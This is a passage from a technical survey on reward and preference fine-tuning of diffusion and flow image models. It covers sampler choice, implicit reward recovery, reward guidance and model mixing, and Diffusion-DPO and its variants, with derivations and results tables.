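The full schedule tolerates the missing noise well, but the smaller settings lose much of their theoretical guarantee. *Physics-Constrained Fine-Tuning* found that reducing the noise left less residual noise in the finished samples but made training slower.

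Guo, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Techniques for Fine-Tuning Flow Models via Adjoint Matching*, argue that the memoryless schedule is sufficient for the tilted distribution but not necessarily the best choice for training with a limited number of steps. The heavy early noise can concentrate training on very noisy images and weaken the reward signal. Developers also have to cap the noise near the start and take smaller steps. Guo and colleagues instead propose tuning a deterministic sampler with a penalty on changes in velocity. They acknowledge that this does not produce exactly the tilted distribution, but report much faster convergence.

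They tested both approaches on SiT-XL/2, which generates images of a requested class of object, using HPSv2 as the reward. Training on all 50 steps raised the score from 0.183 to 0.279 with a stochastic sampler and 0.290 with a deterministic one. Training on only the last ten steps gave 0.319 and 0.316, respectively. The deterministic sampler's advantage disappeared once training left out the early steps, which fits their explanation. But HPSv2 was also the training reward, so these scores do not show which model came closer to the tilted distribution.

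### Training with noise and generating without it

Developers who tune with a stochastic sampler often switch to a deterministic one for generation because it is faster and more consistent. The switch is harmless only if the network outputs the true score of its own noisy images, and after tuning it may no longer do so.

For flow models, the optimal step shifts the reference mean by Δg_t²∇V_t/β, where Δ is the step length. The network produces this shift by changing its score, which affects a stochastic step both through the velocity and through the separate score term. Equating the two gives

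β × (tuned score − reference score) = (2a² / (a² + 2)) ∇V_t

The factor is 1 at a = √2 and about 0.39 at a = 0.7. The difference between the two networks' scores gives the gradient of the soft value directly only at a = √2.

The same change affects a deterministic sampler differently. Suppose again that the data follow N(0, 1), r(x_0) = x_0 and β = 1, but let the noise act from the very start. The stochastic sampler used in training then gives the tilted distribution N(1, 1) for every positive a, whereas running the tuned network deterministically gives N(4/(a² + 2), 1). The deterministic mean is 1 at a = √2. For smaller a, the model moves further from the reference than the tilted distribution does (the mean is 1.61 at a = 0.7), and for larger a it moves less far.

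In *Understanding Sampler Stochasticity in Training Diffusion Models for RLHF*, Sheng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) study the resulting gap in average reward. They multiply the original sampler's noise by a constant k, so k = 1 is the memoryless setting. For one-dimensional Gaussian data and a reward that peaks at 1, they bound the gap independently of k. If T is the length of the noising process, the gap is at most about 1/(2T) for one common type of diffusion model and e^(−T²)/2 for another.

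These bounds are reassuring only for a special case, in which tuning can change a single number. For every value of that number, the network outputs the exact score of a shifted Gaussian, so changing the sampler causes no error except that from a finite noising process. In the calculation above, however, tuning could change the score freely at each noise level, and the gap did not vanish as the process became longer.

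Sheng and colleagues also prove a general bound on the distance between the two distributions of finished samples. The bound grows in proportion to the larger of k and k². Multiplying the bound by the reward's maximum rate of change gives a bound on the reward gap. That rate can be very large for images because, as Beltran-Velez and colleagues point out, a few pixels along an edge can determine whether a hand looks well formed.

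The experiments are more encouraging. Sheng and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion v1.5 with DDPO for 200 steps, using ImageReward as the reward. The original model scored 0.32 with a deterministic sampler.

| Noise multiplier k | Deterministic sampler | Stochastic sampler |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| 1.2 | 0.92 | 1.03 |
| 1.5 | 0.77 | 0.91 |

Most of the improvement therefore carried over to deterministic sampling, and slightly more noise than usual helped. Tuning may not have caused the remaining gap, because the original model already scored about 0.16 higher with the stochastic sampler at k = 1.2, and that gap had narrowed to 0.12 by the end of training.

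In a longer run with PickScore as the reward and k = 1.2, the gap between the stochastic and deterministic samplers on ImageReward, which was not part of training, shrank from 0.160 to 0.020 over 1,400 steps. The gap on PickScore fluctuated between 0.09 and 0.18 without a clear trend. Training then collapsed. In another version of the paper, Sheng and colleagues report that PickScore had risen to 22.4 with the stochastic sampler and 22.3 with the deterministic one, but had fallen to 18.9 and 17.0 by step 1,476. The similarity of the scores under both samplers did not predict the collapse.

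On FLUX.1, the researchers trained with a method that mixes stochastic and deterministic steps. The reward gap approached zero, and at k = 1.2 fully deterministic sampling scored higher on ImageReward than the mixture. A small gap in average reward is encouraging for image quality, but it doesn't show that the two samplers produce the same distribution, or that the difference between the networks' scores gives the gradient of the soft value.

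## What can the recovered reward be used for?

The difference between the tuned and reference scores points towards higher implicit reward. Researchers have used this difference to train a separate reward network that shows how two models differ, and to strengthen or weaken the effect of tuning during sampling without further training.

### Learning a reward from two models

Log ratios of denoising steps can score only a stored trajectory. Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2023), in *Extracting Reward Functions from Diffusion Models*, train a small network that scores a sample directly. They start from a base model and an "expert" model, which in most of their experiments had learned from better demonstrations and not from a reward. They look for a function ρ, the relative reward, whose gradient turns the base model's score into the expert's:

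∇ρ(x_t, t) = expert score − base score

With exact scores, ρ is the log ratio of the two models' densities at that noise level, plus a constant. This is the marginal implicit reward divided by β, so the method does not require the value of β.

Each training example is a clean sample with noise added at a random level. Both frozen models compute a score for it, and the loss is the squared distance between the gradient of ρ and the difference of the two scores. Training needs neither the original reward nor a simulator of the task.

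#### Why the difference has to be a gradient

We could find how much higher ρ is at one point than at another by integrating the score difference along a path between them. This defines a reward only if every path gives the same total, which is true exactly when the score difference is the gradient of some function. Exact scores are gradients, but a network's output need not be.

Suppose that for two-dimensional samples (x, y) the difference between the networks' outputs is (1 − 0.2y, 0.2x). The constant part, (1, 0), is the gradient of ρ = x. The rest, (−0.2y, 0.2x), circulates around the origin, so integrating the difference counterclockwise around the unit circle gives 0.4π, about 1.26. A gradient would give zero, so no function has this difference as its gradient. Nuti and colleagues therefore use the gradient field closest to the difference. If the samples are spread evenly in all directions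 around the origin, that field is (1, 0), and training recovers ρ = x.

The formal definition of the recovered reward gives equal weight to every point in space and requires the squared difference between the two models' scores to have a finite integral. Even N(0, 1) and N(1, 1) fail this requirement, because their scores differ by 1 everywhere. The training loss avoids the problem by averaging over noisy data, but it puts no constraint on the reward far from those data.

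#### What the experiments recovered

The clearest test used simulated mazes, where each expert's goal is known. The base model was trained on trajectories with random goals, and each of 32 expert models was trained on trajectories to one fixed goal. The learned reward peaked at the expert's true goal in 78% of cases, and the success rate was almost the same in simple and complex mazes. A classifier that received only this reward distinguished expert trajectories from base ones with 84% accuracy on average, ranging from 65% to 97% across experts.

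In a second test, the researchers used the learned reward to steer models that control simulated running robots. The reward raised a weak base model's average performance from 27.8 to 32.4, whereas a classifier trained to tell base from expert trajectories left it at 27.8. For a stronger model that wasn't used to train the reward, the average rose from 71.4 to 78.8 with the reward and to 75.7 with the classifier.

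The image experiment compared Stable Diffusion with Safe Stable Diffusion on prompts designed to provoke unsafe images. The learned reward distinguished the two models' outputs with over 90% accuracy, and the lowest-scoring images typically contained disturbing material. However, the two models have identical weights and differ only in the sampling procedure, which the safe version changes to steer images away from undesirable prompts. The network therefore learned the effect of guidance rather than fine-tuning. The accuracy measures how well the reward identifies which model produced an image, not how well it detects harmful content.

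### Changing the strength of tuning while sampling

Jin and colleagues use the score difference directly, in a method called Reinforcement Learning Guidance. A common way to steer a diffusion model is to add the gradient of a reward, multiplied by a strength η, to its score. The gradient of the implicit reward is β times the score difference, so the steered score is

reference score + ηβ × (tuned score − reference score)

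Only the product w = ηβ matters, so the user can choose w without knowing β. For a flow model, the velocity is a multiple of x_t plus a multiple of the score. The weights 1 − w and w add up to 1, which leaves the x_t term unchanged and gives the guided velocity

v = (1 − w) v_ref + w v_θ

This is classifier-free guidance with the tuned and reference models in place of the prompted and unprompted ones. Setting w = 0 gives the reference model, and w = 1 gives the tuned model. Values in between weaken the tuning, and values above 1 extrapolate beyond it.

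The argument for what w does starts from the tilted distribution. If the tuned model has converged to it, then

p_ref^(1−w) p_θ^w ∝ p_ref exp(w r / β)

The right-hand side is the optimum for a KL weight of β/w, so w = 2 should have the same effect as retraining with half the KL weight.

Jin and colleagues tested this on a one-dimensional flow model. The reference distribution had 70% of its samples in a peak at −2.5 and 30% in a peak at 2.5. They tuned the model with the reward r = 0.1x and β = 0.3. The optimum for these settings has about 70% of samples in the right-hand peak, and the predicted share at w = 2 is 93%. In their plots, the guided samples closely match the predicted curves for several values of w, but they report no numerical measure of the match.

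#### Results on images

They then applied the method to existing tuned models. The last column of the table gives the best result from several values of w tried on the test prompts, so the smallest gains may be partly due to chance.

| Model | Score | w = 0 | w = 1 | Best with w above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | GenEval | 64.4% | 93.2% | 94.4% (w = 1.4) |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | text accuracy | 54.3% | 88.6% | 93.0% (w = 2.8) |
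| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | PickScore | 21.75 | 23.29 | 23.59 (w = 2.6) |
| Stable Diffusion XL | PickScore | 21.66 | 22.69 | 22.71 (w = 1.2) |
| Stable Diffusion v1.5 | PickScore | 20.03 | 20.39 | 20.56 (w = 2.4) |
| Stable Diffusion v1.4, tuned for large files | file size relative to original | 1.00 | 1.35 | 1.43 (w = 1.6) |

Extrapolation helped every model, but most gains were much smaller than those from tuning. Relative to tuning, it added the most for Stable Diffusion v1.5, which tuning had changed least. Some gains came with losses on other metrics. For example, the text-rendering model's aesthetic score fell from 5.40 at w = 0 to 5.20 at w = 1 and 5.00 at w = 2.8.

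These results also test the theory that w replaces β with β/w. If it did, the trained reward would never fall as w increased, because lowering β in the tilted distribution can never lower the expected reward. But for the model tuned for large files, relative file size fell from 1.43 at w = 1.6 to 1.37 at w = 3, so guidance at large w was not equivalent to reducing the KL penalty.

### Why the argument is only approximate

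One problem is that recovering the reward this way assumes the tuned model has converged to the tilted distribution. The file-size model was tuned with DDPO, so it has no β. Jin and colleagues acknowledge the assumption and note that GRPO has a different optimum.

The choice of sampler also affects the mean. In the earlier Gaussian example, switching to a deterministic sampler after tuning with a = 0.7 already had the same effect on it as w = 1.61.

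#### Mixing at each noise level

Mixing scores, like classifier-free guidance, does not generally sample from the intended distribution, even with a perfectly tuned model. *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) explains that multiplying two noised distributions gives a different result from multiplying the clean distributions and then adding noise.

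*Information-Theoretic Classifier-Free Guidance with Adaptive Schedule Optimization* (2026) derives formulas for both. In terms of rewards, they multiply the reference density of a noisy image x_t by these factors, apart from a constant:

- **Intended distribution, with noise added:** E_ref[exp(w r / β) | x_t]
- **Mixed scores:** (E_ref[exp(r / β) | x_t])^w

The first averages the powers, whereas the second raises the average to a power. They are equal when w = 1, and also for a finished image, because its reward is no longer uncertain. Otherwise they can differ substantially.

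Of the two earlier noisy images, A is certain to get a reward of 1, and B has an even chance of 0 or 2. With β = 1 and w = 2, both formulas multiply the density of A by 7.4. For B, the correct factor is 27.8, but mixing gives only 17.6, because it uses B's soft value for β = 1, which is 1.43, instead of the correct value, for β = 0.5, which is 1.66. Mixing therefore undervalues noisy images that still have a chance of a very good outcome.

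The errors persist in the finished samples. For example, if the reference is N(0, 1), the reward is r(x) = −x²/2 and β = 1, then the tuned model is N(0, 1/2). A deterministic sampler for the tuned model multiplies its starting noise by 1/√2. Mixing its velocity with the reference model's at guidance weight w changes that factor to (1/√2)^w, so the guided samples have variance (1/2)^w, whereas the optimum for β/w has variance 1/(1 + w).

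| w | Intended variance | Variance of guided samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.06 |

When w is above 1, guidance reduces the variety of samples more than lowering β would. With a linear reward, r(x) = x, guidance would match the effect of a lower β exactly, because the uncertainty about the final reward is the same for every noisy sample.

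*What does guidance do?* (2024) analyses a more extreme case. Suppose tuning removes all images of one kind and leaves the relative probabilities of the others unchanged. The product p_ref^(1−w) p_θ^w is then the same for every w above 0, so changing w should have no effect. But as w increases, guided samples move away from the removed images and their diversity falls towards zero. A noisy image near the boundary between the removed images and the rest could still become either kind, so mixing penalises it even if it would have become one of the images that tuning kept.

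The one-dimensional test did not reveal this error because the error is small there. If we treat each peak as a single point and solve the guided sampling equation numerically for w = 2, about 91% of samples end up on the right, instead of the intended 93%. That difference would be hard to see in a plot.

### Comparing guidance with retraining

A more direct test is to retrain the model with a different β and compare the results. Manujith, Teoh and colleagues (2026), in *DeRaDiff*, did this for Stable Diffusion XL with six KL weights from 500 to 10,000. Their method mixes the Gaussian denoising steps of the tuned and reference models. When the two have the same variance, as they normally do, the new step keeps that variance and has the mean

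(1 − w) μ_ref + w μ_θ

This is the stochastic version of the guided velocity. Starting from the model tuned with β = 2,000, they tried to reproduce the other five:

| β of retrained model | w | PickScore, retrained | PickScore, guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 4 | 0.2273 | 0.2243 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 0.2314 | 0.2296 |
| 5,000 | 0.4 | 0.2311 | 0.2312 |
| 8,000 | 0.25 | 0.2312 | 0.2309 |
| 10,000 | 0.2 | 0.2308 | 0.2305 |

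Manujith and colleagues emphasise that the errors for w below 1 are under 0.15%, but PickScore hardly changed over this range. The model tuned with β = 2,000 scored 0.2313 without guidance, and using that score for the last three rows would have been nearly as accurate. HPSv2 gives better evidence, because guidance reduced the average error for those three models from 0.0011 to 0.0006.

Extrapolation was less accurate. At w = 4, guidance correctly predicted a fall in the score but overstated its size by about three-quarters. The researchers suggest that values of w above 1 can make the variance of the mixed step invalid. That cannot happen when the two models' variances are equal, so errors in the mixed means are a more likely explanation. The researchers also warn that individual images may differ from the retrained model's even when the average scores match.

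The method could still save a lot of compute, since tuning one of these models took about 336 GPU-hours. A developer could use guidance to narrow the range of β and retrain only at the promising values.

### Combining several tuned models

Mixing can also combine models tuned on different rewards. If model i has reward r_i and the user gives it weight w_i, with the weights adding up to 1, the sampler uses the weighted average of the models' velocities to imitate a model tuned on Σ w_i r_i. *Diffusion Blend* (Cheng, Doudi et al., 2025) tested this on two versions of Stable Diffusion v1.5, one tuned with DPOK on ImageReward and the other on VILA, an aesthetic scorer. It compared mixing with retraining on the combined reward and with "rewarded soup", which averages the networks' weights.

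| Weight on ImageReward | Retrained | Mixed while sampling | Rewarded soup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.24 / 0.38 | 0.05 / 0.38 | −0.20 / 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.34 / 0.14 | 0.27 / 0.21 | −0.12 / −0.04 |
| 0.8 | 0.43 / −0.11 | 0.36 / −0.01 | 0.21 / −0.14 |

Each cell gives the ImageReward score and then the rescaled VILA score; the original model scored −0.22 / −0.14. Mixing did as well as retraining on the combined reward when the weights were equal, and slightly worse at the other two settings. Rewarded soup did much worse. Training used only 25 prompts about coloured objects, but the test used 1,000 new prompts of a similar kind.

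Running two models doubled the time per image from about 5.5 to 11 seconds. Cheng and colleagues avoid most of the extra time by running only one model at each step, chosen at random with probability w_i. Over many small steps, the random choices average out, and at equal weights this version scored 0.31 / 0.14 in 5.6 seconds. This method cannot extrapolate beyond a tuned model, because that would require a negative probability.

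Combining rewards by averaging their soft values introduces another error, because the average is not the soft value of the combined reward. Suppose a noisy image is equally likely to lead to a picture with rewards (2, 0) or one with rewards (0, 2). With equal weights, the combined reward is always 1, so the correct soft value is 1. But at β = 1, each reward has a soft value of 1.43, so their average is also 1.43. Averaging therefore favours this noisy image over one that always leads to (1, 1), even though every outcome has the same combined reward.

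Both kinds of mixing would be exact if each model used the expected reward instead of the soft value, because expected rewards are additive and do not depend on β. Cheng and colleagues use this approximation to justify their method and warn that it may fail when β is very small.

Zhang, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Step-level Denoising-time Diffusion Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, instead change the training objective so that the expected reward is the correct quantity. At each step, their model maximises the reward expected if the reference model finished the image, minus a KL penalty for that step alone. They prove that combining the optimal steps for several rewards then gives exactly the optimal step for the weighted reward. Their formula also allows models with different step variances and gives more weight to those with smaller variances.

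This guarantee applies to their new objective, whose optimum is not generally the tilted distribution. It does not cover their experiments, where they tuned the models with DPOK. With equal weights, their method scored 0.61 on ImageReward and 0.26 on VILA, compared with 0.38 and 0.04 for rewarded soup. They did not compare it with retraining on the combined reward, or with the simpler velocity average, which requires equal variances.

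## How can a diffusion model be tuned on preferences without a reward model?

Most of the tuning methods so far need a function that can score any image. When the goal is to please people, that function is usually a reward model trained on human choices, and the tuned model can exploit its mistakes. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced for language models in 2023, trains the model directly on those choices, without a reward model. The tuned model and its reference together define an implicit reward, which a developer can fit to human choices in the same way as a separate reward model.

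### From choices to a loss

DPO uses the same Bradley–Terry model of choice as ImageReward and other preference models. The probability that a person prefers image x_w (the winner) to image x_l (the loser) is σ(r(x_w, c) − r(x_l, c)), where σ without a subscript is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). The model assumes that a single number describes the appeal of each image for a given prompt. If people choose A over B 80% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, the odds multiply, so the model predicts that they choose A over C 94% of the time. The model cannot distinguish two groups with opposite tastes from one group with no preference.

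For the optimal model p*, an image's reward is β log(p* / p_ref) plus β log Z(c), as shown earlier. The second term is the same for both images, so it cancels when we subtract the loser's reward from the winner's. Replacing p* with the trainable model p_θ leaves a loss that contains neither a reward model nor Z:

L = −E[log σ(β log [p_θ(x_w | c) / p_ref(x_w | c)] − β log [p_θ(x_l | c) / p_ref(x_l | c)])]

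The quantity inside σ is the margin. With β = 1, a model that has doubled the winner's probability and halved the loser's has a margin of log 4, so it predicts that people choose the winner 80% of the time. Each update raises the winner's log-probability and lowers the loser's, weighted by β times the probability the model assigns to the wrong choice. Pairs that the model already ranks correctly and confidently therefore have little effect.

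If many people voted on each pair, the loss would be lowest when the predicted probabilities matched the vote shares, and the margins would equal the true differences in reward. Most datasets have only one vote per pair, so the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, and a flexible enough model can increase the margin indefinitely, whatever β is. The KL penalty behind the derivation may therefore constrain the model much less than it appears to.

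### From finished images to denoising errors

DPO needs the probability of a finished image, which a diffusion model cannot compute. *Diffusion Model Alignment Using Direct Preference Optimization* (Wallace, Dang and colleagues, 2023) replaces this probability with quantities that are easy to compute. The method, Diffusion-DPO, involves several approximations.

#### Rewarding whole trajectories

Wallace and colleagues give each trajectory a reward R and define r(x_0, c) as the average of R over the trajectories by which the tuned model could have reached x_0. This makes the reward depend on the tuned model's weights, but they ignore that dependence in the rest of the derivation. They also replace the marginal KL with the path KL, which makes the objective a lower bound on the original.

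The best distribution over trajectories is again a tilted version of the reference, and Z cancels as before. Let ℓ_t be the log ratio of one denoising step:

ℓ_t = log [p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t, c) / p_ref(x_{t−1} | x_t, c)]

The loss becomes

L = −E[log σ(β E[Σ_t (ℓ_t^w − ℓ_t^l)])]

The outer average is over pairs of images, and the inner average is over the trajectories that could have led to them. Sampling those trajectories would mean running the tuned model backwards from a given finished image, which is intractable.

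#### Moving the average outside

A sum over T steps is T times the average over a randomly chosen step. The function −log σ is convex, so its value at an average is never more than the average of its values (Jensen's inequality). Moving the averages over t and x_t outside therefore gives an upper bound:

L ≤ −E[log σ(βT E[ℓ_t^w − ℓ_t^l])]

The inner average now covers only x_{t−1}, and training needs only one noise level per pair. The bound can be loose. For example, if the quantity inside σ is 3 at half of the steps and −1 at the other half, its average is 1, which gives a loss of 0.31, but the bound is 0.68. Minimising the bound also favours models that spread a preference evenly over the steps, although the original loss depends only on the total.

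#### Noising the image instead of denoising it

The noisy images x_t should still come from the tuned model's trajectories, but Wallace and colleagues add noise to the finished image with the forward process. This substitution is exact only if the tuned model's trajectories to an image have the same distribution as noised versions of that image. Otherwise, the result is not a guaranteed bound. They also support the loss by deriving it as a form of reinforcement learning that learns from trajectories generated by another process.

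#### Comparing the errors

Once we know x_0 and x_t, the forward process gives a Gaussian distribution for x_{t−1}, so the inner average has an exact formula. It depends on how much tuning has changed the model's squared error in predicting the noise:

d(x_t) = ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t, c)‖² − ‖ε − ε_ref(x_t, t, c)‖²

A negative d means that the tuned model denoises the image better than the reference does. The average of ℓ_t is −d(x_t) multiplied by

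η_t⁴ / (2σ_t² b_t² (1 − η_t²))

With the common choice σ_t = η_t, this weight is about 1/2 next to the finished image and only about η_T²/2 next to pure noise, typically 0.01 or less. Wallace and colleagues use a constant weight instead, as ordinary diffusion training does, which gives the noisier steps much more influence. They absorb this constant and T into β, and the final loss is

L = −E[log σ(−β (d(x_t^w) − d(x_t^l)))]

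For each pair, training adds noise to both images, runs both networks on each and compares the four errors. It doesn't need to generate images. The best values of β were between 2,000 and 5,000, but these include the absorbed factors, so they are not comparable with the β of 0.001 in DPOK.

### What human raters preferred

Wallace and colleagues tuned the base model of Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) on Pick-a-Pic v2, a collection of choices by users of an image-generation website. After they removed ties, the dataset had 851,293 pairs covering 58,960 prompts. The images came from an earlier version of SDXL and from Dreamlike, a fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion v1.5.

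To test the result, they generated images for 1,632 prompts from PartiPrompts and 3,200 from the HPSv2 benchmark. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk compared the tuned and original models' images, choosing which they preferred given the prompt, which was more visually appealing, and which fitted the prompt better. Five workers judged each comparison, and the majority vote decided it.

| Tuned SDXL compared with | PartiPrompts: preferred | HPSv2 prompts: preferred |
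|---|---|---|
| SDXL base model | 70.0% | 64.7% |
| SDXL base model plus refiner | 69% | 64% |

The refiner is an extra model that improves details, and the combined system has almost twice as many parameters as the tuned model. With this many prompts, chance would move the percentages by only a point or two. Results for visual appeal and prompt matching were similar. In a separate test of 100 image edits, raters preferred the tuned model's version 65% of the time and the original's 24%, with the rest tied.

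These are human judgements on prompts outside the training set, so they are stronger evidence than a higher score from a reward model. They measure the improvement over the original model, not over other ways of tuning it. Wallace and colleagues note that the most widely shared preference was for energetic, dramatic images, and that some people may prefer quieter ones.

Any amount of supervised fine-tuning on the winning images alone made SDXL worse. The researchers think this is because SDXL was already better than the models that produced those images. Diffusion-DPO still improved SDXL on the same data, so it must have learned something from the differences within pairs that it could not have learned by imitating the winners.

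The researchers also tuned Stable Diffusion v1.5 on labels from PickScore, which picked the winner in each pair. The tuned model beat the original in 63.3% of comparisons on general preference, up from 59.8% with human labels. They suggest that PickScore reduces noise in the human votes. However, this method brings back a reward model, and the tuned model can learn the reward model's errors from the labels.

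#### The implicit reward as a judge of images

The tuned model can also predict which of two images people will prefer, by comparing the error changes d for both images over ten random noise levels. On the Pick-a-Pic v2 validation set, the accuracies were:

| Scorer | Agreement with human choices |
|---|---|
| SDXL tuned with Diffusion-DPO | 72.0% |
| PickScore | 64.2% |
| Stable Diffusion v1.5 tuned with Diffusion-DPO | 60.8% |
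| HPS | 59.3% |
| CLIP | 57.1% |
| Aesthetic predictor | 51.4% |

PickScore's training data even included these pairs. The tuned SDXL therefore contains a useful reward for human preference, although the error differences only approximate its log density ratio.

### Generating new images during training

Diffusion-DPO learns from a fixed set of images made by other models, so it gets no feedback on new kinds of image that the tuned model starts to produce. D3PO, from *Using Human Feedback to Fine-tune Diffusion Models without Any Reward Model*, instead has the current model generate two trajectories for each prompt. A person chooses the better finished image, and the method applies a DPO loss to each denoising step:

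−log σ(β (ℓ_t^w − ℓ_t^l))

D3PO uses the trajectories that were actually sampled, so every ℓ_t has an exact Gaussian formula and it does not need the forward-noising approximation. However, someone has to label new images during training. D3PO also treats every step of the winning trajectory as better than the corresponding step of the losing one, which is often false.

In the earlier two-step example, the path through 0.5 to 2 beats the path through 1.5 to 0 because its final reward is 2 instead of 0. But the winning path's first step has an implicit reward of 0, while the losing path's has 1. For this pair, D3PO would push the first step in the wrong direction, which is the credit assignment problem again. Diffusion-DPO also applies the preference for a whole image to one noise level at a time once it moves the average outside the logistic function.

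#### Matching differences in reward

PRDP, the regression method described earlier, compares whole trajectories instead. It still needs a reward function, because it trains on numerical differences in reward rather than on choices.

Deng and colleagues prove that a model whose log ratios match the reward differences for every pair of trajectories must be the optimum of the KL-regularised objective. Matching every pair means that the quantity

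log [p_θ(x_{0:T} | c) / p_ref(x_{0:T} | c)] − r(x_0, c) / β

is the same for any two trajectories with the same prompt. It can therefore depend only on the prompt, so call it f(c). Rearranging gives

p_θ(x_{0:T} | c) = p_ref(x_{0:T} | c) exp(r(x_0, c) / β) exp(f(c))

Because probabilities must add up to 1, exp(f(c)) must equal 1/Z(c), so the model is the tilted distribution over trajectories. Conversely, the tilted distribution matches every pair. The same argument justifies the original DPO loss when there are enough votes to determine every difference in reward.

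The proof requires a perfect match for all pairs, which PRDP's fixed starting noise usually rules out. It does not establish how close a model with a small remaining error is to the optimum. The published code averages the log ratios over the 50 denoising steps instead of adding them, so a stated β of 3 × 10⁻⁵ acts like 6 × 10⁻⁷ in the formula.

Deng and colleagues compared training on newly generated images with training on 51,200 images from the original model, using the same number of reward evaluations and updates. Training on new images took about 10 of its 100 rounds to match the final scores from training on the original model's images, and then kept improving.

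Comparing images within a prompt may also explain why PRDP stayed stable on the large prompt set and DDPO did not. DDPO trained on each of those prompts only about five times, too few to estimate the prompt's average reward well. Without per-prompt averages, DDPO was unstable even on 45 prompts. In the large run, PRDP raised the HPSv2 score on unseen Pick-a-Pic prompts from 0.2665 to 0.3050, while DDPO lowered it to 0.2501. HPSv2 is an automatic score and was also the training reward.

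### When the preferred image gets worse too

The Diffusion-DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two error changes. A model that denoises the winner better by 1 and the loser worse by 1 has the same loss as one that denoises both worse, the winner by 1 and the loser by 3. In *Diffusion-SDPO*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that training Stable Diffusion v1.5 could increase the errors on both images even as the margin between them grew as intended. After long training, the generated images had oversaturated colours and texture artefacts.

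Both images pass through the same network, so changes that raise the loser's error can raise the winner's as well. Let g_w and g_l be the gradients of the winner's and loser's errors with respect to the weights, and multiply the loser's part of the update by λ. A small step of size η changes the winner's error by approximately

−η (‖g_w‖² − λ g_w · g_l)

If g_w · g_l is zero or negative, the winner's error cannot increase. Otherwise it stays level or falls only if

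λ ≤ ‖g_w‖² / (g_w · g_l)

For example, if g_w = (1, 0) and g_l = (2, 1), an ordinary update with λ = 1 makes the winner worse, and λ must be at most 0.5 to prevent this.

Computing these gradients separately made each training step about 72% slower, so Fu and colleagues use the networks' prediction errors instead and reduce λ by a further safety factor, chosen by experiment. This added almost no time and gave nearly the same scores, but the guarantee no longer strictly holds. Even with the exact gradients, it would hold only for small steps.

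### Changing the bound or the divergence

Zhu, Xiao and Honavar, in *DSPO*, object that Diffusion-DPO minimises only an upper bound on its loss, which may limit its performance. They instead use score matching to train the model towards the score of the images that people prefer. Fu and colleagues note that this method gives the winning image increasing weight as training proceeds.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment*, object to the direction of the KL divergence that Diffusion-DPO minimises. They show that, with many samples per prompt from the reference model, the trajectory version of Diffusion-DPO minimises the KL divergence from the target to the model. KL-regularised reinforcement learning minimises the divergence in the opposite order, D_KL(p_θ ‖ p*), as shown in the earlier derivation of the tilted distribution.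 Both divergences are zero when the model matches the target, so the choice matters only when the model cannot match it.

Suppose the target has two equal peaks at −3 and 3, each with variance 1, and the model can produce only a single Gaussian. Minimising the divergence from target to model gives N(0, 10), which covers both peaks but puts many samples in the empty space between them. Minimising it in the opposite direction gives a narrow Gaussian that covers one peak and misses the other.

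Li and colleagues' method, DMPO, uses this opposite order. If u is the margin from the Diffusion-DPO loss, its loss for one pair is

σ(u) log [σ(u) / (1 − α)] + σ(−u) log [σ(−u) / α]

where α is a small assumed probability that the label is wrong. The loss is lowest at u = log((1 − α)/α), which is about 4.6 for the setting α = 0.01. Unlike ordinary DPO, it therefore gives the model no reason to increase the margin forever. This may account for some of DMPO's benefit, separately from the direction of the divergence.

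In theory, DMPO matches reinforcement learning only when β = 1 and the samples come from the reference model, but the experiments used pairs from other models. DMPO also keeps Diffusion-DPO's forward-noising approximation. Concentrating on one peak can discard images that many people like. In a two-dimensional test where 60% of the preferred data lay around one point and 40% around another, DMPO's samples gathered around the larger group.

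#### What the automatic scores show

Fu and colleagues evaluated all of these methods on prompts from the HPSv2 benchmark, using only automatic scores. "Safeguard" is their adjustment of the losing sample's gradient.

| Method | SD v1.5: PickScore | SD v1.5: ImageReward | SDXL: PickScore | SDXL: ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.2088 | −0.05 | 0.2290 | 0.90 |
| Supervised tuning on winners | 0.2168 | 0.66 | 0.2228 | 0.85 |
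| Diffusion-DPO | 0.2131 | 0.17 | 0.2288 | 1.02 |
| Diffusion-DPO with safeguard | 0.2174 | 0.62 | 0.2308 | 1.03 |
| DSPO | 0.2168 | 0.65 | 0.2273 | 1.01 |
| DSPO with safeguard | 0.2172 | 0.66 | 0.2293 | 1.07 |
| DMPO | 0.2131 | 0.32 | 0.2302 | 1.02 |
| DMPO with safeguard | 0.2182 | 0.71 | 0.2308 | 1.05 |

On Stable Diffusion v1.5, imitating the winning images works about as well as DSPO or the safeguard, though both look like large improvements over Diffusion-DPO. The training images are better than this model's own, so any method that gives more weight to the winners will benefit. SDXL is a more demanding test because imitating the winners makes that model worse. On SDXL, DSPO and the safeguard improve on Diffusion-DPO slightly at most, and DSPO without the safeguard scores below it on both measures.

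DMPO's results also differ between research groups. On the same benchmark, Li and colleagues report an ImageReward score of 0.64 for DMPO on Stable Diffusion v1.5, twice the 0.32 in the table. No official code was available, so Fu and colleagues wrote their own version and used a learning rate a thousand times smaller. On SDXL, Li and colleagues found that DMPO and Diffusion-DPO performed similarly. For Pick-a-Pic prompts, DMPO's image had the higher PickScore 51.5% of the time and the higher aesthetic score 45.4% of the time.

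DMPO is the only one of these repairs supported by human judgements. Li and colleagues collected about 1,500 judgements on images for 100 prompts, with two or three people judging each pair. Raters preferred DMPO's images to those of every alternative, both overall and for visual appeal and match with the prompt. But the study used Stable Diffusion v1.5, where it is hardest to tell whether gains come from using preferences better or from imitating better images.

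### Ranking good examples above the model's own

*Ranking-based Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models from Implicit User Feedback* (Wu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) does without pairs altogether. Its method, Diffusion-DRO, starts from a set of good images, called demonstrations, and looks for a reward that ranks them above the model's own samples on average. Using the log ratio as that reward leads to the loss

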